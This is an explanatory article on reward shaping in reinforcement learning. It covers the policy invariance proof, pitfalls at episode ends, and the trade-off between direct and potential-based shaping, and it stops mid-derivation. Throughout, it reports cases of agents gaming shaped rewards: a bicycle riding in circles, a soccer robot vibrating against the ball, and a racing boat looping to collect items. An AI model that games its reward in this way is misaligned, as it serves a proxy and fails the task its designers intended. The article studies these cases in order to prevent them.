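# Reward shaping in theory and practice: the policy invariance guarantee and training speed with neural networks

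## Reward shaping and its two aims

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The designer adds rewards to the ones that define the task, usually for signs of progress, in the hope that the agent will need less practice. For example, if a robot's task reward is one point for opening a door, the designer might add a fraction of a point for each centimetre its hand moves towards the handle.

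The term "shaping" comes from animal training, where B. F. Skinner developed the idea of reinforcing closer and closer approximations to the behaviour the trainer wants. *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides by Parr (2024), uses the example of a dog that has to fetch slippers. The trainer rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally only for bringing them. A trainer who rewarded only the complete task might wait forever for the dog to do it. The term has a slightly different meaning in reinforcement learning, where the designer of an algorithm more often adds one extra reward to the task's reward and leaves it there throughout training, instead of repeatedly changing what earns a reward.

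### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. At each step the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions, which may involve chance, is its policy, π.

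What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode or an endless run:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and gives more weight to rewards that come sooner. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, Murphy (2025) calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes at the end of 15 steps and 0.84 at the end of 17. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count.

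Three quantities built on the return come up constantly. The value Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The Q-value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them,

Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s),

or how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds in any state. There can be several, but they all share the same Q-values, which researchers write Q∗(s, a). An agent that knew Q∗ would have nothing left to work out, since in each state it could simply take the action with the largest Q∗.

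Murphy gives the example of a column of three squares with an exit at each end. Leaving by the bottom exit earns 1 and everything else earns 0. With γ = 0.9, moving down has a Q∗ of 1 in the lowest square, 0.9 in the middle one and 0.81 in the top one.

### Two families of learning methods

Q-learning estimates Q∗ from experience. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, often all zero at the start. After each step it corrects the entry for the action it has just taken:

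Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the difference between a new estimate and the old one, where the new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest entry in the next state. The learning rate η sets how far the entry moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally takes a random one to learn about alternatives. With a table, the estimates provably converge to Q∗ in the limit if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and η shrinks at a suitable rate. This proof does not establish how long the agent will take to learn a decent policy.

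Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's numerical parameters directly. The agent acts for a while, and the algorithm then shifts the parameters in the direction that seems to raise the expected return, so that actions that came before high returns become more probable. The estimated direction is noisy because the return after any one action also depends on luck and on every later action. Many of these methods therefore also learn a critic, which estimates state values, and judge each action by its advantage over the critic's prediction. For many kinds of policy, these methods provably converge, but only to a local optimum, a policy that is better than similar policies but may still be much worse than a very different one.

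A table becomes impractical when the states are, for example, camera images or video game screens, because almost every state the agent meets is new. A function approximator then replaces the table. This is a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, that computes an estimate for any state, including states the agent has never visited. It can replace the table of Q-values, the critic or the policy itself. Unlike correcting a table entry, correcting a network on one state changes its output on many others, which allows it to generalise but also spreads errors. The proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies, and the estimates can even diverge, growing without bound.

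### Why sparse rewards make learning slow

In many tasks the reward is zero nearly everywhere. A robot learning to open a door, for example, may get zero for every failed attempt, however close it came. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, note that learning from sparse and delayed rewards can take an excessively long time. To show how much experience large projects use, they cite OpenAI Five, which played 180 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 per day of training.

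Part of the difficulty is exploration. Until the agent receives its first reward, it has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it acts more or less at random. Suppose that reaching a goal takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, and that any mistake ends the attempt. A random policy will succeed about once in a million attempts, and until it does, the agent has no reward to learn from.

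The other part is credit assignment, or deciding which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward. Murphy traces Q-learning in the column of three squares, starting from a table of zeros with η = 1. In the first episode the agent wanders until it leaves by the bottom exit, and only the entry for that final move changes, to 1. In the second episode the entry for moving down from the middle square rises to 0.9, and in the third the entry for the top square rises to 0.81. The reward's effect moves back one square per episode, so an agent that walked straight down a column of 300 squares would need 300 walks before the reward affected its estimate for the first move. Some methods carry a reward back over many steps at once, which helps a good deal, but they still have no reward to carry back until the agent first reaches the goal by chance.

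Shaping is meant to ease both problems. During training the agent receives R + F, where R is the true reward, which defines the task, and F is the shaping reward, which the designer adds. Parr uses the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart. If the only signal is a penalty when the pole falls, all other states look equally good to the agent until the penalty has propagated back through its value estimates. With a shaping reward that depends on how far the pole leans from upright, the agent quickly gets evidence that leaning is bad. Feedback comes sooner after each action, so credit is easier to assign. The agent also spends more of its exploration near good states, so it should find the true reward sooner.

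### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known failure of shaping comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. They trained it with Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning that carries rewards back over several steps. In their first experiments, the agent earned a bonus whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it headed in the opposite direction. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

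The designers wrote that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", in a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on a 1999 paper of the same name. The bicycle received a bonus on the part of each lap where it headed towards the goal, and no penalty on the part where it headed away. It therefore finished each lap back where it began with a net gain in reward, and could go round again. The agent had learned successfully, since it had found behaviour that the function rewarded, but the designers had not noticed that the function rewarded riding in laps.

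Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of four states and a goal to the right of the last one. Each move between neighbouring states earns −1, the move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Now add a bonus of 3, meant to hurry the agent to the goal, for every move to the right between two of the four states. Going straight from the far end to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a step right followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1 and returns the agent to where it was, so it can always earn more by delaying the goal for another round trip, even though each round trip earns −2 under the true reward.

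If the bonus were 1 instead of 3, a round trip would lose 1, and going straight to the goal would still be best. So an added reward of this kind does not always corrupt a task, but the designer has to know the other rewards well enough to set its size, which is hard in a larger problem. Parr gives the example of a soccer robot that earns rewards for scoring and, as a hint, for getting the ball. If the rewards for touching the ball add up to more than a goal is worth, the robot vibrates against the ball and never tries to score.

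Randløv and Alstrøm's agent did eventually learn to keep the bicycle upright and steer it to a target 1,000 metres away, using one neural network for balance and another for steering, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024).

### Unchanged task, faster learning

Reward shaping has two aims that are easy to confuse. Parr lists them separately: the best policy under the shaped reward should be the same as the best policy under the true reward, and the shaped problem should somehow be easier to solve. Behboudian and colleagues also separate these aims and add a third, that the designer should be free to use any advice as the extra reward.

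The first aim has a precise form. Policy invariance is the property that every policy optimal under the shaped reward is optimal under the true reward, and the reverse. The bicycle's bonus lacked it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one family of shaping rewards always has it. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns each state a number for how promising it looks, and the shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is

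F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is called potential-based shaping. Any other added reward, such as a bonus for being near the goal, is called direct shaping.

The second aim is to improve sample efficiency, so that the agent needs less experience to reach a given performance under the true reward. Ng, Harada and Russell found in experiments that particular potentials, built from distances and subgoals, could cut learning time substantially. Their proof of policy invariance, however, covers every potential, including ones that don't help. A potential that is zero everywhere adds nothing to the reward and so cannot speed up learning, and one that rises with distance from the goal steers an untrained agent in the wrong direction. Parr warns that a terrible choice of shaping function can slow convergence and waste exploration, even though the optimal policy stays the same.

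A direct bonus can also speed up training without a guarantee that it preserves the optimal policy. It might change which policy is optimal in the limit and still help the agent find a better policy than it otherwise would within the few million steps that a project can run. Or it might happen to be harmless, like the bonus of 1 in the row of four states, without a general proof that it is. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes shaping as "powerful but precarious", which fits both its potential to speed up training and the risk that it changes the task.

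Policy invariance can be proved mathematically, but it is not in itself a reason to shape a reward, since leaving the reward unchanged also preserves the task. People shape rewards to speed up learning, and a proof about which policies are optimal does not determine how soon a learner will find a good one, especially a learner with a neural network and a limited budget.

Researchers and practitioners have responded to this in roughly three ways. Some hold that designers should stay within the potential-based form, because a poor potential only slows training, whereas a poor direct bonus can keep the agent from learning the intended task. Others give up the guarantee and use direct shaping because it is easier to write, often works, and still lets them check the finished policy against the true reward. Still others look for methods that can use any advice a designer offers to speed up learning,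 without changing which policy is optimal.

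## The case for keeping the guarantee

The bicycle rode in laps because its agent received a bonus for progress towards the goal but no penalty for losing that progress. Potential-based shaping adds the penalty. With F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), a move to a much more promising state earns a positive shaping reward, and the return move earns a negative one of about the same size. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, an experimental comparison on a robot locomotion task, contrasts this with direct shaping, which rewards the agent at each step for the current value of Φ rather than for the improvement in Φ.

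Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding an F of this form does not change the set of optimal policies, whatever the potential, the true reward and the transition probabilities are. They also proved a converse, that no other added reward preserves the optimal policies in every environment. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), Porteus established a result similar to the first in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

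### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Take any run of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards along it is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The opening bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the next one, once multiplied by γ, contributes −γΦ(s₁). The same happens to Φ(s₂), Φ(s₃) and every later potential, so after T steps only the two ends of the sum are left:

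γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ stays within fixed limits, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whichever states the agent visits after s₀.

Nothing in this calculation depends on which actions the agent took or how the environment chose the next state. The shaped return of every run from s₀ is therefore its true return minus Φ(s₀), and the same holds for averages over many runs. If a tilde marks quantities under the shaped reward, then for every policy π

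Ṽπ(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s)

Q̃π(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s)

Suppose one policy is worth 10 from some state and another is worth 9, and the designer has given that state a potential of 50. Under the shaped reward, the policies are worth −40 and −41, so the first is still better by 1. The same holds for any two policies and any start state, so shaping preserves the ranking of policies, including which ones are optimal. Advantages don't change either, because Φ(s) is subtracted from both the Q-value and the state value and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

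Klassen remarks that the guarantee also covers near-optimal policies. For example, a policy that falls 0.5 short of the best possible value under the shaped reward also falls 0.5 short under the true reward. This matters in practice because a learner with limited training rarely reaches an exact optimum.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same cancellation by counting visits to states instead of following a single run. Each time the agent enters a state, it gains γ times that state's potential, and each time it leaves, it loses the potential. Apart from the start, an agent leaves a state as often as it enters it, so once discounting is accounted for, the gains and losses balance for every policy. Only the potential of the start state remains, and the agent does not control where it starts.

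The cancellation applies only to the total, so the shaping rewards on single steps can look alarming. If Φ = −10 in some state and γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still there earns −9.9 + 10 = 0.1 on every step, apparently for doing nothing. Over an endless run, those rewards add up to 10 after discounting. An agent that starts in the same state and does anything else also collects a discounted total of 10 in shaping rewards, so standing still gives no advantage.

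### A loop between two states

A task with two states, A and B, shows the difference between the two kinds of shaping. The agent starts in A and can move to B. From B it can return to A or exit, which earns a reward of 4 and ends the episode. No other move earns anything, and γ = 0.9. Starting from A, exiting as soon as possible is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and looping between A and B forever is worth 0.

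The designer wants the agent to reach B sooner. They could add a direct bonus of 1 for every move from A to B, or use potential-based shaping with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(exit) = 0.

| | True reward | With direct bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from A to B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Exit from B | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Value from A of looping for ever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |
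| Value from A of leaving at once | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

With the direct bonus, the agent collects 1 on its first step and another 1 every two steps after that, so looping is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26. Leaving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the best policy under the shaped reward never leaves.

In the potential form, the move to B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 and the move back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The move back comes one step later, so its discounted reward is −0.9 and the round trip earns a total of 0. Leaving is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6, which equals its true value because A has a potential of 0.

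A smaller direct bonus would have been harmless, because with the exit worth 4, looping beats leaving only if the bonus is above about 0.84. But this limit depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the agent values distant bonuses almost as much as immediate ones, and the limit falls to about 0.08. In a larger task with many possible loops and several bonuses, the designer would have to work out a limit that accounts for all of them together.

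No such limit applies to the potential. If Φ(B) were 100, the move to B would earn 90, the move back would cost 100 and the exit would earn 4 − 100 = −96. Leaving at once would still be worth 90 − 0.9 × 96 = 3.6, and looping would still be worth 0. (Whether this makes training less sensitive to the designer's choice of weights is a matter for experiment.)

### What the converse claims

In their abstract, Ng, Harada and Russell claim only a limited converse: apart from multiplying every reward by a positive constant, which is harmless, other changes to the reward can lead to worse policies when the designer assumes nothing more about the task. For any added reward F that lacks the potential form, there is some task, with its own transition probabilities and true reward, in which F changes which policy is optimal. Parr explains that, without discounting, F must add up to zero around every cycle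 of states to be safe in every task, because otherwise the agent could gain reward in some task by going round a cycle.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) give a proof in *Calculus on MDPs* that starts by assuming F never changes the set of optimal policies, whatever the true reward and the transition probabilities.

1. Let the true reward be zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, so every policy must also be optimal when F is the only reward.
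2. Suppose two endless runs from the same state s had different discounted sums of F. In an environment where the agent could choose between those runs, one choice would earn more than the other, which contradicts step 1. The sum therefore depends only on s. Call it −Φ(s).
3. Consider a run whose first move is from s to s′. Its sum is F(s, a, s′) from the first move plus γ times −Φ(s′) from the rest, and by step 2 it equals −Φ(s). Rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the potential form.

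Step 1 also shows that an added reward F that always keeps the best policies on top must keep all the others in order too. Every policy earns the same amount from such an F, so adding it preserves the entire ranking.

Step 2 depends on how freely one may choose the environment. The 1999 version allows any action in any state to lead to any other state, as if the designer knew nothing about how the environment works. A designer usually knows more. In a gridworld, a common test task in which the agent moves between neighbouring squares, the designer knows that the agent cannot jump to the far corner, even without knowing where the walls are or how often a move fails. This raises the question of whether ruling out such jumps would make other kinds of shaping safe.

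Jenner and colleagues proved that, even when the designer knows something about the transition probabilities, potential-based shaping with a bounded potential is generally still the only added reward that is safe for every true reward and every set of transition probabilities consistent with that knowledge. The result requires only a condition they call "distinguishing actions": if s′ and s″ are both possible successors of a state, then there are two different actions, one that may lead to s′ and one that may lead to s″. Roughly, the designer cannot rule out that the agent has a choice between them.

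The condition holds even when the designer knows the dynamics completely, provided that each action has only one possible outcome, because reaching two different states then always takes two different actions. The loop between A and B is an example. Even a designer who knows the map perfectly can't safely use the direct bonus there without also knowing that the true reward makes the exit worth more than about 4.74.

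When transitions are random, some shaping rewards without the potential form also preserve the optimal policy. Suppose a single action leads to one of two states on the toss of a fair coin. A shaping reward of +1 for heads and −1 for tails averages to zero whatever the agent does, so it cannot favour one policy over another, although in general it lacks the potential form. Grześ shows more generally that an added reward does not change the optimal policy if its expected value is the same for every state and action. However, a designer has to know the transition probabilities to build such a reward. If the coin turned out to be biased, the reward would no longer average to zero and could favour some policies over others.

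Direct shaping may still be harmless in a particular task. The converse shows only that for each non-potential reward there is some task in which it misleads the agent, and the designer's task may not be one of these. With an exit worth 10, for example, the direct bonus of 1 does no harm, because leaving is worth 10 and looping is still worth 5.26. Without the potential form, however, the designer has to analyse the task to know this.

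### The same discount factor, and a fixed potential

The proof has conditions, and it is easy to break them in code without noticing.

The γ in F has to be the one the learner uses for its returns. Parr notes that people sometimes leave it out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). That difference can be split into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracket is ordinary potential-based shaping. The remainder is a bonus on every step for being in a state with a high potential. The bonus is small when γ is close to 1, but if an agent stays in such a state forever, the discounted total equals the full value of Φ. In the loop between A and B, leaving out γ makes looping worth 0.53 instead of 0. With an exit worth 4, leaving is worth 3.7, so the agent should still leave. With an exit worth 0.4, leaving is worth only 0.46, so the agent should loop under the shaped reward, although under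 the true reward leaving is worth 0.36 and looping is worth 0.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies generated shaping rewards that do not enforce the discount correction and include other terms, such as penalties for stagnation. It therefore does not claim policy invariance for them.

The potential must also be bounded, which it always is when there are finitely many states. Jenner and colleagues show how an unbounded potential can break the guarantee, using an infinite line of states on which the agent can only move outwards from the middle. Almost any reward on this line can be written in the potential form, including one that favours going left over going right, if the potential grows fast enough to offset the discounting. The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) then does not shrink to zero.

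The original theorem assumes a potential that stays the same throughout training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey of shaping methods that change as the agent learns, restricts the classical guarantee to a "time-invariant potential". Later work extended it to potentials that change over time, with F = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t), where each potential is the one in use when the agent is in that state. The terms still cancel in pairs, but they would not if the designer recomputed both potentials with the newest version of Φ at every step.

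### Where episodes end

Most training runs consist of episodes that stop, and this is where the guarantee most often fails. If an episode ends after N steps, the shaped return is

true return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), but it can influence which state it ends in and when, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) acts as an extra reward for ending in a state with high potential.

In an example from Grześ, an agent in a state with potential 0 chooses between two exits. One earns a true reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the exits are worth 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the exit with no true reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the exits are worth 900 and 109.

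The theorem is meant to protect against even terrible advice, such as a potential of 1,000 for a worthless exit. Milder errors can also make the agent choose wrongly. If two exits are worth 5 and 4, and the designer assigns them potentials of 1 and 3, then at γ = 0.9 their shaped values are 5.9 and 6.7, and the agent takes the exit worth 4.

This is consistent with the proof because the two describe slightly different situations. Theorists often treat a terminal state as one that the agent enters and never leaves, with a true reward of zero on every later step. The agent then keeps receiving a shaping reward of γΦ − Φ forever, and together those rewards exactly cancel the leftover term. A real program stops the episode at the terminal state, so the agent never receives them.

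Grześ's remedy is to set Φ(s_N) = 0 in whatever state an episode ends. The last shaping reward is then −Φ(s_{N−1}), which cancels the potential the agent has built up. In the example with two exits, the shaped values return to 0 and 100. Grześ had earlier suggested making the final shaping reward itself zero, but explains in the 2017 paper that this doesn't work because the leftover then comes from the state before the end, where potentials can differ just as much.

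Without discounting, the rule is slightly looser. The terminal states can all share any constant potential, because it adds the same amount to every episode. Klassen illustrates the potential form on the row of four states with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and gives the goal a 9 as well. This causes no problem because there is only one goal and no discounting. With γ below 1, a nonzero constant C leaves a term γᴺC, which depends on the episode's length.

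In an endless task with γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 for every step survived is harmless, and it has the potential form, with Φ = −10 everywhere. In a task that can end, the same bonus gives the agent a reason to delay the end. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* also raises this risk for repeated bonuses. Setting the terminal potential to zero removes the incentive to stall, because the final shaping reward becomes 0 + 10 = 10, which equals the discounted total the agent would have earned from the bonus by continuing forever.

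### Time limits

Many training programs also cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. Grześ treats such a cut-off as the end of the episode, so the state where it happens needs a potential of zero in that episode. The same state keeps its ordinary potential in any episode that continues past it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same rule to truncated episodes. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) treats this as a time-dependent potential that equals Φ at every step except the last, where it is zero, no matter when the episode ends.

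Forgetting to set the final potential to zero matters more when episodes are short. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that with any finite horizon, the return still includes the final potential, multiplied by γ to the power of the number of steps. With γ = 0.99, about 37% of the final potential remains after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, about 0.004% remains, which hardly matters unless the potentials are huge.

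Grześ's rule of setting the potential to zero at the cut-off is correct only when the learner counts no reward after that point, as it should if the time limit is part of the task. Often the limit is only a convenience of training, and the learner adds its own estimate of the value of continuing from the last state. Under the shaped reward, an accurate estimate is V(s_N) − Φ(s_N), and the −Φ(s_N) cancels the leftover term. The designer should then keep the ordinary potential at the cut-off, because setting it to zero would introduce an error.

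Setting terminal potentials to zero also has a drawback. Suppose the true reward is zero except at the goal, and a robot's hand is a centimetre from the door handle when time runs out. The robot loses all its accumulated potential on the last step, so its shaped return is −Φ(s₀), the same as if it had never moved. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that all episodes that miss the goal end up with the same return under this rule. It therefore keeps the terminal potentials, giving up the guarantee of an identical optimal policy for a stronger effect on learning speed. With zero terminal potentials, the robot still gets informative rewards along the way, but an algorithm that compares episodes only by their total rewards would not distinguish the near miss from an episode in which the robot never moved.

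### Bad advice costs time, not the task

When the conditions hold, a badly chosen potential doesn't change which policy is optimal. Suppose the designer of the loop between A and B had mistakenly treated B as a bad state and set Φ(B) = −1. The move to B would have a reward of −0.9, and an untrained agent would probably avoid it for a while. But the exit would now earn 4 + 1 = 5, so leaving at once would still be worth −0.9 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.6, while looping would be worth 0. An agent that keeps exploring can learn this. Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with different Q-values, and experience can correct bad starting values. For this reason, Parr describes the damage from even a terrible potential as limited.

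A faulty direct bonus has no such limit, and better training makes the harm worse. A weak learner might miss the profitable loop and reach the exit by luck, while a strong one will find the loop and stay in it. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls this risk of arbitrary reward changes "hacking" or "hijacking" of the original task. With a potential, more training and better algorithms bring the agent closer to what the designer asked for, because the shaped and true rewards rank policies the same way.

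The guarantee also lets the designer separate the task from the hints that help the agent learn it. The true reward defines the task and is the only part that has to be right. The potential contains the hints, which may be rough guesses, come from another person or carry over from a similar task. Someone can rewrite them without checking again that the task is the same. Under direct shaping, every hint becomes part of the task, so the designer of the soccer robot has to weigh each new bonus against the value of a goal and against all the other bonuses.

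The guarantee also makes training easier to interpret. With the terminal condition in place, the shaped return from a given start is the true return minus a known constant, so a rising curve of shaped returns means that the agent is getting better at the task itself. The bicycle agent's shaped return, by contrast, could have risen as the agent got better at riding in circles. If training with a potential produces a poor policy, the designer knows that the added reward did not make that policy optimal. The cause is the true reward, the learner, the exploration, the amount of training, or a potential that made the search slower than necessary.

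## The case for accepting its loss

Many engineers who train robots with reinforcement learning use shaping rewards that lack the guarantee. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, observe that most successful work in robotics has relied on direct shaping. The argument for this choice is roughly as follows. Training stops long before the agent finds an optimal policy, so a guarantee about optimal policies is of little use. Useful advice often doesn't fit the potential form. The true reward only approximates what the engineer wants. And if a direct bonus does distort the behaviour, the engineer will notice when testing the finished policy. All four claims are at least partly right, but each faces a serious objection.

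### Training stops before the optimum

Jeon and colleagues write that, in practice, the choice of function approximator, the exploration method and many other settings keep the agent from converging to the true optimal policy in reasonable time. A project that can train for only ten million steps needs the policy that is best after ten million steps. If the robot learns to walk by then with a direct bonus but not with a potential, it hardly matters that the potential would have led to a better walk after ten billion steps.

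Jeon and colleagues gave up the guarantee even for their potential-based rewards. Using the learner's discount factor of 0.99 in the shaping reward made training unstable, so they used γ = 1 for shaping and kept 0.99 in the learner. They acknowledge that this mismatch technically sacrifices policy invariance, but found that training converged far more stably and quickly.

Potential-based shaping keeps all policies in the right order, including half-trained ones, but a correct ranking doesn't determine which policies the agent will find. An agent with little experience can chase an early shaping reward for a long time before it learns about the later penalty that cancels it. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which trains language models, uses a shaping reward that preserves the optimal policy, but caps that reward because the model might over-exploit it during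 training and neglect the main objective.

None of this shows that direct shaping is any faster, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Advice that doesn't fit a potential

Behboudian and colleagues argue that it may be "difficult or impossible" for a person to express advice as a potential. In one of their tasks, an agent balancing a pole on a cart earns an extra 0.1 whenever it pushes the cart in the direction the pole is leaning. This advice is sensible, but it concerns the action, and an ordinary potential scores only the states before and after it. Researchers have extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, but the agent then has to add the potential back to its Q-values when it chooses an action, which is awkward for a policy gradient method that has no Q-values.

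Some advice is easy to write only because it is incomplete. In another task from the same paper, the goal is in the bottom right corner of a grid, and the agent earns 1 for every move right or down and nothing for other moves. An agent can collect 1 on every second step by moving right and left forever, much like the agent that rode its bicycle in circles. A potential that counts squares from the top left corner gives similar advice, but also penalises moves left or up.

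Advice about states is simple to convert because, as Jeon and colleagues point out, any direct reward R(s) can serve as the potential. So the difficulty is mostly with advice about actions, or about events that span several steps.

However, the conversion changes what the robot is rewarded for. A direct reward for an upright torso applies on every step the robot stays upright, while the potential-based version rewards it only for straightening up and penalizes it for leaning over. That is fine if the engineer only meant to give a hint. But if the engineer wants the finished robot to walk upright, the converted reward cannot make it do so, because it doesn't change which policy is best.

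### What the true reward leaves out

The task reward for a walking robot usually measures how closely the robot matches a commanded speed, which it might do by shuffling or dragging its feet. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) adds a reward for humanoid robots based on the time each foot spends in the air, to encourage proper steps instead of shuffling. It also penalizes sliding feet and an overly wide stance, and includes a term to keep the soles level. The engineer wants these behaviors in the finished robot, so an optimal policy that ignored them would be a failure.

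One could reply that such terms belong in the true reward. The engineer can define the task as matching the speed, staying upright and moving smoothly, and use a potential for the hints. Jeon and colleagues do part of this. Their baseline reward combines speed tracking with penalties for high torques and abrupt actions, and they treat only body orientation, height and joint positions as shaping.

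*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives a reason for this separation. It studies agents that exploit a gap between the written reward and the designer's intent, and it uses potential-based shaping so that the shaping does not become a "second, uncontrolled source" of divergence. An imperfect written reward is not a good reason to widen that gap through shaping.

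In practice, though, it is often hard to separate the reward terms that describe the desired behaviour from those that only help the robot learn it. A reward for lifting the feet helps an untrained robot discover walking, but the engineer also wants the feet to lift. The engineer usually doesn't know how much speed to give up for a more upright torso, either. Engineers often settle this by adjusting the weights until the gait looks right. They are then relying on their own judgement of the gait, and there is no fixed true reward whose optimal policies the guarantee could preserve. The true reward is much easier to write down in a game with a clear winner.

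### Checking the finished policy

Engineers can judge a policy by measures other than its shaped return. Jeon and colleagues compare policies by their baseline rewards alone and also watch them run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a broad overview of the field, says that engineers must log real task metrics separately from the training reward. If the shaped return keeps rising while the task metric stays flat, they have good reason to suspect the added reward.

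Gross failures are easy to spot this way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a boat racing game in which the agent received rewards for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. A record of finishing positions would show this immediately.

Subtler failures are harder to find, because a test covers only the behaviour it measures and the situations it includes. Bahrpeyma recommends trying deliberately misspecified shaping signals, testing on states and trajectories held out from training, and looking for profitable cycles, which is a lot more work than watching a few runs. When a test does find a problem, the engineer has already spent the compute on a training run, and has to work out which of perhaps a dozen terms caused the problem before training again.

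It is also hard to know how often engineers miss such problems. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems in *AI Finds A Way*. They note that researchers seldom document such cases formally and mostly share them as anecdotes. The published record therefore can't provide a failure rate for direct shaping.

### Two parts of the shortfall

The disagreement becomes clearer if we split the final policy's shortfall into two parts. Let J(π) be the expected true return of policy π from the start of the task. Let π∗ be an optimal policy under the true reward, π_F an optimal policy under the shaped reward, and π_T the policy the agent has when training stops. Then

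J(π∗) − J(π_T) = [J(π∗) − J(π_F)] + [J(π_F) − J(π_T)].

The first bracket is the loss from optimising the shaped reward perfectly. The second is the gap between that optimum and the policy the agent reached. Potential-based shaping makes the first bracket zero, but puts no limit on the second.

Suppose a learner trained with potential-based shaping, which carries the guarantee, ends training with a return 3 below the optimum. With a direct bonus instead, the policy that maximizes the shaped reward has a true return 1 below the optimum, and the learner ends training 0.5 below that. Its total shortfall is 1.5, half what it was with the guarantee. This is the simplest form of the practitioners' case, but experiments would have to show whether real tasks have numbers like these.

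The first bracket cannot be negative, because no policy beats π∗ under the true reward. The second bracket can be negative if the agent ends up with a policy that is better at the task than π_F, which is only the best policy under the shaped reward. In the loop between states A and B, for example, the best policy with the direct bonus of 1 never leaves, so the first bracket is 3.6. If a half-trained agent hasn't discovered the loop and leaves, the second bracket is −3.6 and the total shortfall is zero.

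With more training, this agent may discover the loop, and its shortfall will then rise from 0 to 3.6. So a direct bonus that looks harmless after ten million steps may not be after a hundred million. An engineer who relies on short training has to recheck the bonus whenever the training budget grows or the algorithm improves.

### How much a small bonus can cost

The first bracket has a simple upper bound. Suppose the task never ends and the added reward always lies between c and c + w.

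1. The discounted sum of the added rewards lies between c/(1 − γ) and (c + w)/(1 − γ), whichever policy the agent follows.
2. The added rewards can therefore favour one policy over another by at most the difference between these limits, which is w/(1 − γ).
3. Under the shaped reward, π_F does at least as well as π∗. If π_F were worse than π∗ by more than w/(1 − γ) under the true reward, the added rewards could not make up the difference. Therefore

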